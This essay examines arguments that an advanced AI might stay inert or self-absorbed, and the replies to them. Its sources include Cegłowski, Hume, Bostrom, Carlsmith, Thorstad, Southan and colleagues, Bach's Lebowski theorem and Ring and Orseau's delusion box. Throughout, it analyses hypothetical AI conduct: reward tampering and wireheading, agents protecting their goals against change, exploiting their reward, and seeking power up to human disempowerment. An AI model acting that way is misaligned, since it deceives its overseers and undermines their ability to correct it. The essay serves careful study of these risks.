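# Why an advanced AI might not act on the world: the case for inert or self-absorbed systems, and the replies

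## What would it mean for an advanced AI not to act?

Most arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity assume a capable system that pursues some goal in the outside world and gathers the means to achieve it. A smaller number of arguments question that assumption, suggesting that a very intelligent machine might have no reason to do anything, might stop once it achieved its goal, or might occupy itself with its own thoughts and sensations. If that were true of every capable system, there would be much less reason to worry about AI.

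Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the idea a popular form in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk given in Zagreb and published on his website, Idle Words. The talk still circulates, and the website Boing Boing summarized it in June 2026 in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* Cegłowski was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book of the same name argues that a machine able to improve itself could quickly escape human control. Three of Cegłowski's many objections concern whether such a machine would act.

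Cegłowski's former roommate was the smartest person he had ever met, but lay around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. Cegłowski suggested that an AI might be like that and do little except persuade people to bring it brownies. He also suggested that high intelligence might cause any mind much smarter than a human to sink into despair or spend all its time in "Buddha-like contemplation". He then considered the paperclip maximizer, a stock example of a hypothetical AI that destroys humanity for raw material because its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Cegłowski thought such a machine would more likely write poems about paperclips, or argue about them on Reddit, because complex minds tend to have complex motives.

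Each of these jokes contains a different claim. The roommate had desires and could satisfy them with little effort. The contemplative mind has turned its attention to its own thoughts. The paperclip poet is busy, but not with anything dangerous. We need some vocabulary to distinguish these cases, and most of it comes from the study of machines that learn by trial and error.

### A robot that collects cans

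*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. At each step it can search for cans, stand still and wait for someone to bring it one, or, if the battery is low, return to its base to recharge. It scores 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

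The robot is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to bring about. Its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is collecting cans. Recharging is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because a charged robot collects more cans. An instrumental goal need not involve anything like an urge. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that people reliably file their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

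The score is the robot's reward signal, the number that a learning system receives after acting and that training pushes it to increase. In the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto treat this signal as defining the agent's goal, which is solely to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. A utility function instead scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, whether or not the agent receives any signal. Suppose the robot's reward comes from a counter on its bin. In an ordinary week, with a working counter, a robot that maximizes reward would be indistinguishable from one whose utility function scores the cans actually collected. If the counter malfunctions and keeps ticking upward, the extra ticks count as gains for the first robot but not for the second.

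The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. The robot tries to maximize the sum

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts. With γ close to 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A steady reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

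Discounting alone can decide whether the robot moves, even if its intelligence and final goal stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that searching brings in an average of one can per step and waiting brings in 0.2. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high four times in five and low otherwise, while a search that starts on a low battery runs it flat half the time. If the robot is in the corridor with a low battery and γ is 0, waiting is worth 0.2, recharging 0, and searching −1 (half a can on average, minus half of the penalty of 3). The robot therefore waits, and because waiting never changes the state of its battery, it waits forever. If γ is 0.9, waiting forever is worth 2, while recharging whenever the battery is low and searching the rest of the time is worth about 7.6, so the robot goes to its base to recharge. The switch comes at a γ of roughly 0.21.

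### Four explanations for an idle machine

A robot could be motionless in a corridor for at least four reasons, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them.

The robot may have no motive. Suppose an engineer replaces its score with a constant 1 at every step. Its discounted total is then 10 (with γ at 0.9) whatever it does, so no action is better than any other. It might wander at random as easily as stay still, and it has no reason to persist in anything. Other systems fall between having no motive and being a single-minded maximizer. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes systems that tend to bring about some result in a range of circumstances without being coherent agents, and so need not seek everything that would help produce it.

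An AI may also not act because its goal is already met. If the goal is to have ten cans in the bin by evening and the bin already holds ten, the AI gains nothing by adding an eleventh. Cegłowski's roommate fits this case best, because he had the things he wanted and saw no point in exerting himself for more.

A third explanation is that the system's motive concerns only its own states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simple agent that earned reward for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. It learned to stop watering and put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any unwatered tomatoes. Such a system is self-absorbed, meaning that it acts only on its own signals, states or thoughts. Cegłowski's contemplative mind would belong in the same class. Wireheading is similar: an agent raises its own reward signal directly instead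 of doing what the signal was meant to measure. Sutton and Barto rule out wireheading by assumption, since they place the computation of reward outside the agent, where the agent can't alter it at will.

Finally, inaction may be the best way to serve the goal. The short-sighted robot with the low battery, for example, has an unsatisfied motive about cans in the world, but it stands still because that scores higher than the alternatives.

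The differences show when circumstances change. If someone empties the bin, the robot that was content with ten cans goes back to work. If the penalty for a flat battery falls far enough, the waiting robot starts to search. If someone tries to lift the bucket, an agent capable enough to foresee what will happen has a reason to hold on to it. Only the robot with no motive has no reason to respond to any of these changes. Anyone who argues that a future AI would be inert, in the sense of taking almost no action although able to, therefore has to specify which of these conditions they mean before others can judge how long the inertness would last.

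### Whether it could happen and whether it would

Cegłowski made both a weaker and a stronger claim. He concluded from the roommate that it is "perfectly possible" an AI won't do much, but he said the paperclip maximizer was "very likely" to end up writing poems. The roommate supports the weaker claim, because a single brilliant idler shows that brilliance and idleness can go together. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also supports it, although Cegłowski rejects that thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which allows for a genius devoted to very little. But Bostrom presents the thesis as a claim about what is possible, and adds that it does not show which combinations would be easy to build. The claim that an advanced AI would probably be inert, and not just that it could be, requires some further fact about the systems people will in practice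 make.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the long-term risks of AI, answered Cegłowski's talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017). On the paperclip poet, it replied that a system needs a complex understanding of the world to act well in it, but its goals can still be simple. A corporation that maximizes its net present value, for example, has one simple aim and makes intricate plans to achieve it. If an agent ranks plans by the number of paperclips it expects from each, it will choose the factory over the poem, however eloquently a human argues for the poem. That is correct, but it assumes the ranking rule, so it again shows only that a single-minded maximizer is possible.

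In reply to Cegłowski's roommate example, MIRI conceded that humans are not maximizers, which suggests that engineers might be able to design advanced systems with limited tasks. But it doubted that they would do so by default. One reason is that systems that solve more problems faster make money, while a perfect player of World of Warcraft that does nothing else would not. Another is that maximization is easier to specify than laziness. Game theory, economics and AI all rest on a mathematics of agents that maximize a utility function, whereas nobody had worked out a comparable formal account of a limited task. MIRI also pointed out that Cegłowski objected to the assumption that any intelligent agent will want to improve itself, whereas Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would be a useful step toward many goals.

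The commercial reason is the stronger of the two and has aged better, because the point about specification assumes that designers write down the machine's objective. Developers do not write out a utility function for a modern language model. They train it, and its dispositions result from that training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a later version that takes account of this in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that training could produce a model that talks and behaves like a lazy person, but predict that the laziness would be superficial and would disappear as developers pushed the system toward feats such as curing cancer. Their main reason is that pushing on the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and then stopping.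 They present this as a lesson from past research and cite no experiment that tests it on a trained system.

### Idle machines can still do harm

Even an inert or self-absorbed machine would not necessarily be safe. Cegłowski's idle AI, for example, gets its brownies by using superhuman persuasion on the people around it. The agent under the bucket harmed nobody, but it left the tomatoes unwatered, and the same neglect would matter more in a system that people relied on to run a hospital or a power grid. A goal that sounds private can also give a system a use for outside resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi forever. That goal has nothing to do with people, but the AI could use more computers to pursue it.

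Yudkowsky and Soares add the problem of delegation. In a shorter companion piece, *Can we just make it lazy?*, they ask what a very lazy person would do on seeing an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand over all the work. A lazy AI would have no objection to building such a successor, or to editing out its own laziness if that took little effort. This argument applies to a system that still wants a job done but would prefer not to do it, and not to a system with no motive at all, since that system would have no job to hand over.

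### How much action the risk argument requires

The case for worrying about AI does not depend on every intelligent system being active. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set it out in six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021):

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
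2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars between them.
5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
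6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith first put the chance of all six at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent.

The word "some" in the fourth and fifth steps is important here. If ninety-nine out of a hundred capable systems only contemplated, the argument could still succeed because of the hundredth, so long as that one had the wrong aims and acted on a large enough scale. The idle systems don't count against the first step either, because it concerns only systems that make and execute plans. To defeat the argument by appeal to inaction, a critic would have to show that practically every system of this kind would end up doing very little, including those that companies deploy because they get things done.

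Thorstad replies that "some" understates what the argument needs, which is for a wide range of agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. In Thorstad's view, the argument's leading defenses do not establish this. The usual support for the third and fourth steps is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals such as survival and resources. Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but says it does not follow that an agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even if sure of escaping, because other things matter too.

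Carlsmith's "some" is about how many systems must act, and Thorstad's objection is mostly about how far they must go, so both can be right. The objection also doesn't depend on agents being idle, since Thorstad's agent goes to work in the hope of a monthly salary and doesn't rob the bank.

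## Does intelligence by itself give a system a reason to act?

A machine might be idle because it has no motive, and the best-known argument that intelligence could not supply one comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume wrote that reason is "perfectly inert", meaning that it can neither cause nor prevent an action or a feeling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he argued that moral distinctions do not come from reason alone, because they can influence what people do and reason alone cannot. If reason alone cannot influence action, a machine could understand everything and still not be inclined to do anything.

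The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reconstructs three arguments Hume gave for the view that reason alone cannot motivate action. The first is that reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects, and neither activity moves someone who is indifferent to the result. The can-collecting robot might know exactly how fast its battery drains and that its base would recharge it, but that knowledge would not send it to the base unless it already wanted cans or a full battery. The second argument is that reason cannot hold back an impulse either, because that takes a contrary impulse, which reason cannot create. Hume thought that when people seem to restrain themselves by reason, the restraint often comes from a passion so calm that they mistake it for reason.

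The third argument is that reason can only find out what is true or false. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a desire doesn't represent anything, so reason cannot correct it. Someone who wants a fruit because it looks delicious from a distance might be wrong about how it tastes, or might choose a way of reaching it that won't work. Reason can correct both mistakes, but the liking for delicious fruit is not a mistake. Interpreters still disagree about whether this argument is sound. The first argument is easier to accept, although it is a generalization from how people behave.

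Hume thought that believing something will bring pleasure or pain is enough to produce a desire for it or an aversion to it. This works in a creature that already feels pleasure and pain, but an AI may have nothing that plays the same role.

### What the orthogonality thesis allows

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An opponent could object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would reach certain beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would give it certain motives. The objection fails if Hume is right that beliefs never motivate on their own. But Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume, and describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate. A strong enough standing desire could override those motives. High intelligence might not lead to those beliefs. Or engineers might build a system so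 alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, yet still searches effectively for ways to bring about some result.

The thesis also depends on a narrow definition of intelligence, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be an excellent planner. The thesis has some limits. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

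The orthogonality thesis is about which final goals an intelligent mind can have, so strictly speaking it does not cover a mind that has none. *Cosmic expansion and AI motivation*, the third in a series of Effective Altruism Forum posts criticizing Bostrom, asks whether an agent needs any final goals at all. If intelligence does not determine which goal a mind has, it is hard to see why it would guarantee that the mind has one. The reasoning behind the thesis therefore allows for both a brilliant mind that wants nothing and a paperclip maximizer, and gives no reason to think either is more likely.

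A mind with no motives at all would be strange, because reasoning is itself an activity. A mind could work out endless truths, and Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that an agent's goals help it decide which ones to look for. A mind with no preferences would have no reason to start on any of them. It would be more like a calculator, which works when someone presses the keys, and its aims would be that person's.

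### Being smart and wanting something

The psychologist Steven Pinker found the same separation of intelligence and goals reassuring. In *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he compared the fear of a robot takeover to a fear that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle. He argued that people who expect a superhuman machine to enslave its makers are confusing intelligence with motivation, because "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He added that machine intelligence need not be a product of natural selection, as human intelligence is. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same case in *Scientific American* in 2019, arguing that the drive to survive and dominate comes from evolution and that a machine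 could be intelligent without it.

Pinker calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence", which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Both think a machine's goals have to come from somewhere other than its intelligence, but they disagree about what goals to expect from that source. Nobody builds jet planes to hunt cattle, but jet planes do cross oceans because airlines want them to.

The usual reply to Pinker is that developers build AI systems to do things. Commenting on *Cosmic expansion and AI motivation*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah suggests treating a system's "motivation" as whatever process it uses to select actions. Reinforcement learning is meant to produce a process that selects the actions that maximize some function. The post itself distinguishes having a goal from being motivated, since a heat-seeking missile has a goal but it is not at all clear that anything motivates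 it. Even if that is true, the missile is still dangerous.

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), argues that current methods already make goals independent of ability. Developers can train a system to excel at maximizing more or less any reward function, including a pointless one. Systems trained on video games have found exploits that let them collect reward by moving in circles forever instead of playing as the designers intended. Such a system is active and very good at what it does, even though what it does serves no purpose.

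Dung is more cautious about future systems. It is unclear whether developers could use just any reward function to train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems. Some philosophers deny that a system trained only to imitate examples can have goals, but that doubt would not apply to commercial language models, which also go through reinforcement learning. So Pinker and LeCun are probably right that intelligence does not by itself provide a motive. But this is reassuring only if training doesn't instill one, and developers have little use for a system that does nothing.

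### Could reasoning create a motive?

The philosopher Michael Huemer disputes Hume's premise. In *Moral Motivation*, a blog post based on his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, he argues that reason sometimes produces moral judgments that can motivate people independently of their desires. If so, a mind that starts with no motives might acquire one by reasoning.

The strong form of moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Internalism alone would not make a superintelligence good. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) explains that objective moral truths would also have to exist (moral realism), and any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them. He calls the three claims together the "Moral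 Realism Tall Order".

Parts of this view are fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41 percent toward internalism, against 45 percent for the opposite view, externalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

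Dung's main objection applies even to strong internalism. It concerns the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational person who seems to make moral judgments but is indifferent to them. Strong internalists usually accept that people can talk and behave this way, but deny that they are making genuine moral judgments. In the same way, an AI could write excellent ethics papers, state that killing is wrong, and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism would imply only that the AI had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. So we can use the doctrine to decide what counts as a moral judgment, but not to predict how a machine will behave.

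The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, as cognitive deficits in psychopaths seem to suggest. Dung replies that a system could be skilled at moral reasoning without wanting to act on it. This defends the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't rule out that the skill and the desire tend to develop together.

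Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, is about general intelligence, meaning ability in virtually every domain. Its second premise, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals, is about the narrower skill of achieving given goals. An AI with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals as humans do, and might realize that making paperclips doesn't justify killing people. Müller and Cannon conclude that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true. A defender of the argument would have to hold that the AI could not reflect on its goals, could but would not, would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones.

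Häggström rules out the first option because it contradicts the definition of superintelligence, and the last because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks the truth lies between the other two. A superintelligent AI would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though it is unclear how often, and would rarely change them. A paperclip maximizer that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, so it should usually keep its current goal.

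Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligent Go player. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it would think of bribing its opponent but would not consider that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that it could consider both ideas, but that the second is false for an agent that cares only about winning at Go. If "negative utility" instead meant breaking the Ten Commandments, the AI could agree that killing breaks them and still kill. Häggström admits that this reasoning would fail if the Tall Order were true, and that it is partly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

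Petersen offers a way for reason to change final goals without internalism. He starts from what he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along, and if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. But real goals are often too vague to act on. Someone who tells a machine to maximize paperclips has not said whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a world with no paper left. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out its own goal as it went. Petersen thinks it could do this by looking for the most coherent fit among its beliefs and possible goals, because coherence is substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

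The next steps are more speculative. Software can be copied and altered, so a machine planning for the future would see no sharp line between its later self and a successor that shares its goals. Petersen argues that there is also no sharp line between the machine and what came before it, including its human designers, so their intentions would be relevant to what its goal is. Since there is no sharp line between the designers and other people either, the machine would have to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen considers ethical reasoning.

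Looking backward is probably the weakest step in Petersen's argument. Shah gives a good counterexample in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, although he was not discussing Petersen. If we learned that someone had created evolution to make organisms that reproduce as much as possible, we would not give up birth control. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, and he excludes machines whose goals are simple enough to specify precisely in advance.

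Even if one of these arguments succeeded, a machine that reasoned its way to moral motives would have something to do, possibly a great deal, so it would not be idle. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the case where the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert as much matter as it could into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure, destroying humanity in the process. A morality of leaving things alone would lead to much less activity, but the agent might still have to intervene when others violated it.

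### Would a reflective mind give up?

Some people expect reflection to have the opposite effect. They say that a mind that thought for long enough would see that its goals are pointless and stop pursuing them. Cegłowski's remark about superhuman despair can be read this way. The argument assumes that nothing is objectively worth doing, or at least that a superintelligence would conclude this. It also assumes that a mind that reached this conclusion would lose its motives.

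The first premise is a respectable position in philosophy, but the second is doubtful. If Hume was right that beliefs alone neither move us to act nor stop us from acting, the belief that nothing matters could remove a motive only in an agent that cared whether its goals were objectively worthwhile. A paperclip maximizer cares about paperclips, not about whether they are objectively worthwhile, so learning that they aren't would leave it with just as much reason, by its own standard, to make them. About a quarter of the metaethicists in Dung's survey accepted or leaned toward moral anti-realism, and they presumably still pursue goals.

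If Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves, the argument that a system would stop acting once it believed nothing matters is only slightly stronger. The beliefs supposed to motivate are beliefs that one ought to do something. "Nothing matters" is not such a belief, and it gives no more reason to stop than to continue.

The idea is probably attractive because people sometimes lose interest in their lives after thinking about them. Häggström suggests that humans search for the meaning of life because they are confused about what their final goals are, or whether they have any. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one commenter describes ethical reasoning as weighing some desires against others, and doubts that it can create new ones. On this view, a crisis of meaning is a conflict among desires that a person already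 has. A machine whose goals came from training could be similarly confused, and Häggström's picture of a mind with perfect insight into a single goal may not fit it. But people in such a crisis often look for another purpose, and a confused machine might do the same.

The argument would apply to one kind of agent: one whose designers gave it only the goal of doing whatever is objectively valuable. If it became certain that nothing is objectively valuable, it would have no motive left. While it remained uncertain, however, it would have a reason to keep investigating and to preserve its ability to act on what it found.

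### Would an agent keep its goals?

Häggström's example of a paperclip maximizer that keeps its goal relies on a more general argument that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies this argument to the paperclip maximizer, which would by default want to stop anyone from tampering with its final goal. If the argument is right, an active agent will tend to resist becoming an inert one.

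The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by the goals it has now. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 10 paperclips on Monday and can decide that night whether to keep its goal or switch to baking cakes. On Tuesday it will make either 10 more paperclips or 10 cakes. Let V₁ be its utility function on Monday, which counts paperclips, and V₂ its utility function on Tuesday, whatever that turns out to be. An agent that maximizes

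V₁(Monday) + V₁(Tuesday)

scores 20 if it keeps its goal and 10 if it switches, so it keeps it. An agent that instead maximizes

V₁(Monday) + V₂(Tuesday)

scores 20 either way, because by Tuesday it would value cakes as much as it had valued paperclips. It would do better still by switching to a goal that was very easy to achieve. An agent that counts only Monday is also indifferent, since it makes 10 paperclips whatever it decides.

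Bostrom allows that an agent judging by its present goals may still sometimes change them. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. It might also want to become more compassionate, or drop a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is worth. Häggström adds a case of blackmail, in which a more powerful AI offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if a paperclip maximizer changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximizer agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

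Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) objects to the argument for instrumental convergence itself. It distinguishes means-rationality (taking suitable means to the ends one has) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents with almost any ends. But the paper argues that abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take the means required by a goal it has at the time. The agent can do everything the goal requires until it abandons the goal, and afterward it no longer has that goal.

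Critics of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* responded on the forum LessWrong, where Southan answered many of them. One critic adapted an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. According to the paper, Marian is never irrational, because on the second day she no longer has a goal to neglect. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that she won't get one unless she goes on wanting it.

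Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs. The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational when it doesn't take a necessary means to its goal, not when it fails to achieve the goal, and that keeping the goal is a necessary means for Marian. The critic seems right about any agent that chooses by comparing futures according to its present goals, and the paper's exception looks hard to justify without assuming that the agent has stopped caring about the future wall.

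Other critics in the discussion said that the paper in effect assumes this. Petr thought the argument worked only for an extremely short-sighted agent, like the one above that counts only Monday. Seth Herd thought the paper's "goals" were not really goals because, unlike desires, they don't make a system pursue anything. Someone who tells the boss that finishing a report is a goal, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying. Southan denied that the argument depends on short-sightedness, but acknowledged that the nature of goals needed more work and was writing another paper about it.

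The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and says the paper does not predict that AIs will abandon their goals. He also finds it plausible that AIs will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals, for reasons other than instrumental rationality alone. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires, and found that instrumental rationality biases them toward preserving those desires. A bias is not a requirement, so this result is compatible with the view that rationality permits an agent to give up its goals.

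An agent would become inert in this way only if it dropped its goal and did not acquire another. If the timing problem is sound, such an agent would not be irrational, but that does not make the outcome likely. In the exceptions Bostrom and Häggström describe, the agent changes its goals because the change serves something it already wants, and it usually ends up with a different goal.

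## Would an agent that could set its own reward do anything else?

A machine with a strong motive might still do very little if it could satisfy that motive by tampering with itself. In a 2018 tweet, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach said that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the contented layabout in the film *The Big Lebowski*. On this view, a paperclip maximizer would see how much work it would take to turn the universe into paperclips and tamper with its own reward instead. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on kottke.org, describes Bach's tweet as tongue-in-cheek.

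*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) traces the word "wireheading" to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. Something similar happened by the early 1980s in EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that searched for useful rules of thumb. One of its rules earned a very high score by listing itself as a co-discoverer of other rules' valuable finds.

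### What the Lebowski theorem assumes

Bach's sentence is a conjecture. Nobody has proved it, and nobody could until someone defined its terms. "Bother" and "harder" suggest that the machine dislikes effort, as Lebowski does. But a machine has no reason to spare itself effort unless the effort costs it something it cares about, for example by delaying its reward or putting it at risk. With that in mind, we can reconstruct the argument like this:

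1. A superintelligent AI does whatever it expects to bring it the most reward, where "reward" means the signal it receives and not the results that its designers wanted the signal to measure.
2. Such an AI could find a way to set the signal to its maximum and keep it there.
3. If a task is hard enough, tampering with the signal brings more reward than doing the task, after allowing for delay and risk.
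4. Therefore, a superintelligent AI will not do hard tasks.

The second premise is plausible for a machine that is much better at engineering than the people guarding it. Whether tampering pays better than working depends on the figures. Suppose a machine earns reward for making paperclips and has a discount factor of 0.9. Honest work brings it 0.6 at every step, which adds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. It could also build a box that feeds it a reward of 1 at every step, but the building takes three steps, during which it earns nothing. The box is then worth

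0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29,

so a machine that maximizes reward builds the box. It would still do so if the building took four steps (6.56), but not if it took five (5.90). With a discount factor of 0.8 it would prefer to keep working even if the box took only three steps, because the box would be worth 2.56 and the work 3. And if honest work already paid 1 at every step, the box would offer no improvement.

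Suppose a second machine's utility function counts the paperclips that actually exist, and working produces 0.6 of a paperclip at each step. Working is again worth 6, but the box is worth 0 because it makes no paperclips. The second machine might fully understand the box and still have no reason to build it.

So the first premise is the important one. Bach's conclusion may hold for an agent that wants its reward signal to be high, but not for an agent that wants something in the world, even if that isn't what its designers intended. If training had left the machine with a confused idea of a paperclip, so that it wanted bent wire of any kind, it would still have no use for the box.

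Africa and Ting prove something closer to a real Lebowski theorem. They consider an agent whose reward depends only on its observations and lies between 0 and 1. They assume that the agent can always tamper, meaning take an action that makes the observed reward 1, and that honest actions never bring an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that always tampers earns 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent could earn. An agent that works for one step and then does whatever is best earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so the best policy is to tamper, whatever the discount factor. The discount factor mattered in the example above because the box took time to build, but here tampering is instant. The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows largely from the assumptions that the agent already maximizes observed reward and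 can always get the maximum without effort.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. Their agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what an agent with a given goal and almost unlimited intelligence would do.

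The delusion box sits between the agent and the world. It runs a program on each observation from the world and passes the output to the agent. Each time the agent acts, it chooses both an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box to run. At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think the box probably exists. The box stands for any method that a real agent might use to control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

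The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it programs the box to replace that part with a 1. It will do this if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without using the box. If r is 0.6, the threshold is about 71 percent. The agent may use the box at a lower probability, because the calculation assumes that an agent that ignored the box would earn a perfect reward at every step if the box didn't exist.

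The goal-seeking agent may also use the box, even though it isn't trying to maximize a reward signal, because Ring and Orseau define its goal as a function of its observations. It scores 1 when it achieves its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose its designers want a full bin, and the agent counts the goal as achieved when its camera shows one. If filling the bin takes ten steps, doing so is worth 2⁻¹⁰. If the box can produce the right images in three steps, using it is worth 2⁻³ multiplied by the probability that the box exists. The agent therefore uses the box if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists.

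This agent may know that the bin is empty when it programs the box. But a function of observations gives the same score to the same images no matter what produced them, so an agent that cares only about that score has no reason to care whether the images are real. Replacing a reward signal with a written goal therefore doesn't prevent wireheading if the goal refers only to what the agent sees.

The prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, uses the box to feed itself a sequence it can easily predict. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It has no lasting use for the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from outputs it had written itself. Ring and Orseau expect only this agent, of the four, to behave as its designers intended.

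They call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they could. The arguments are convincing for the agents they describe, but three of the four agents use the box because their utility functions score the agents' own inputs, and designers could choose a different kind of utility function. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that an agent should build a model of the environment from its observations, and that its utility function should score what is in the model. If such an agent tampered with its camera, it would still model the bin as empty and would gain nothing.

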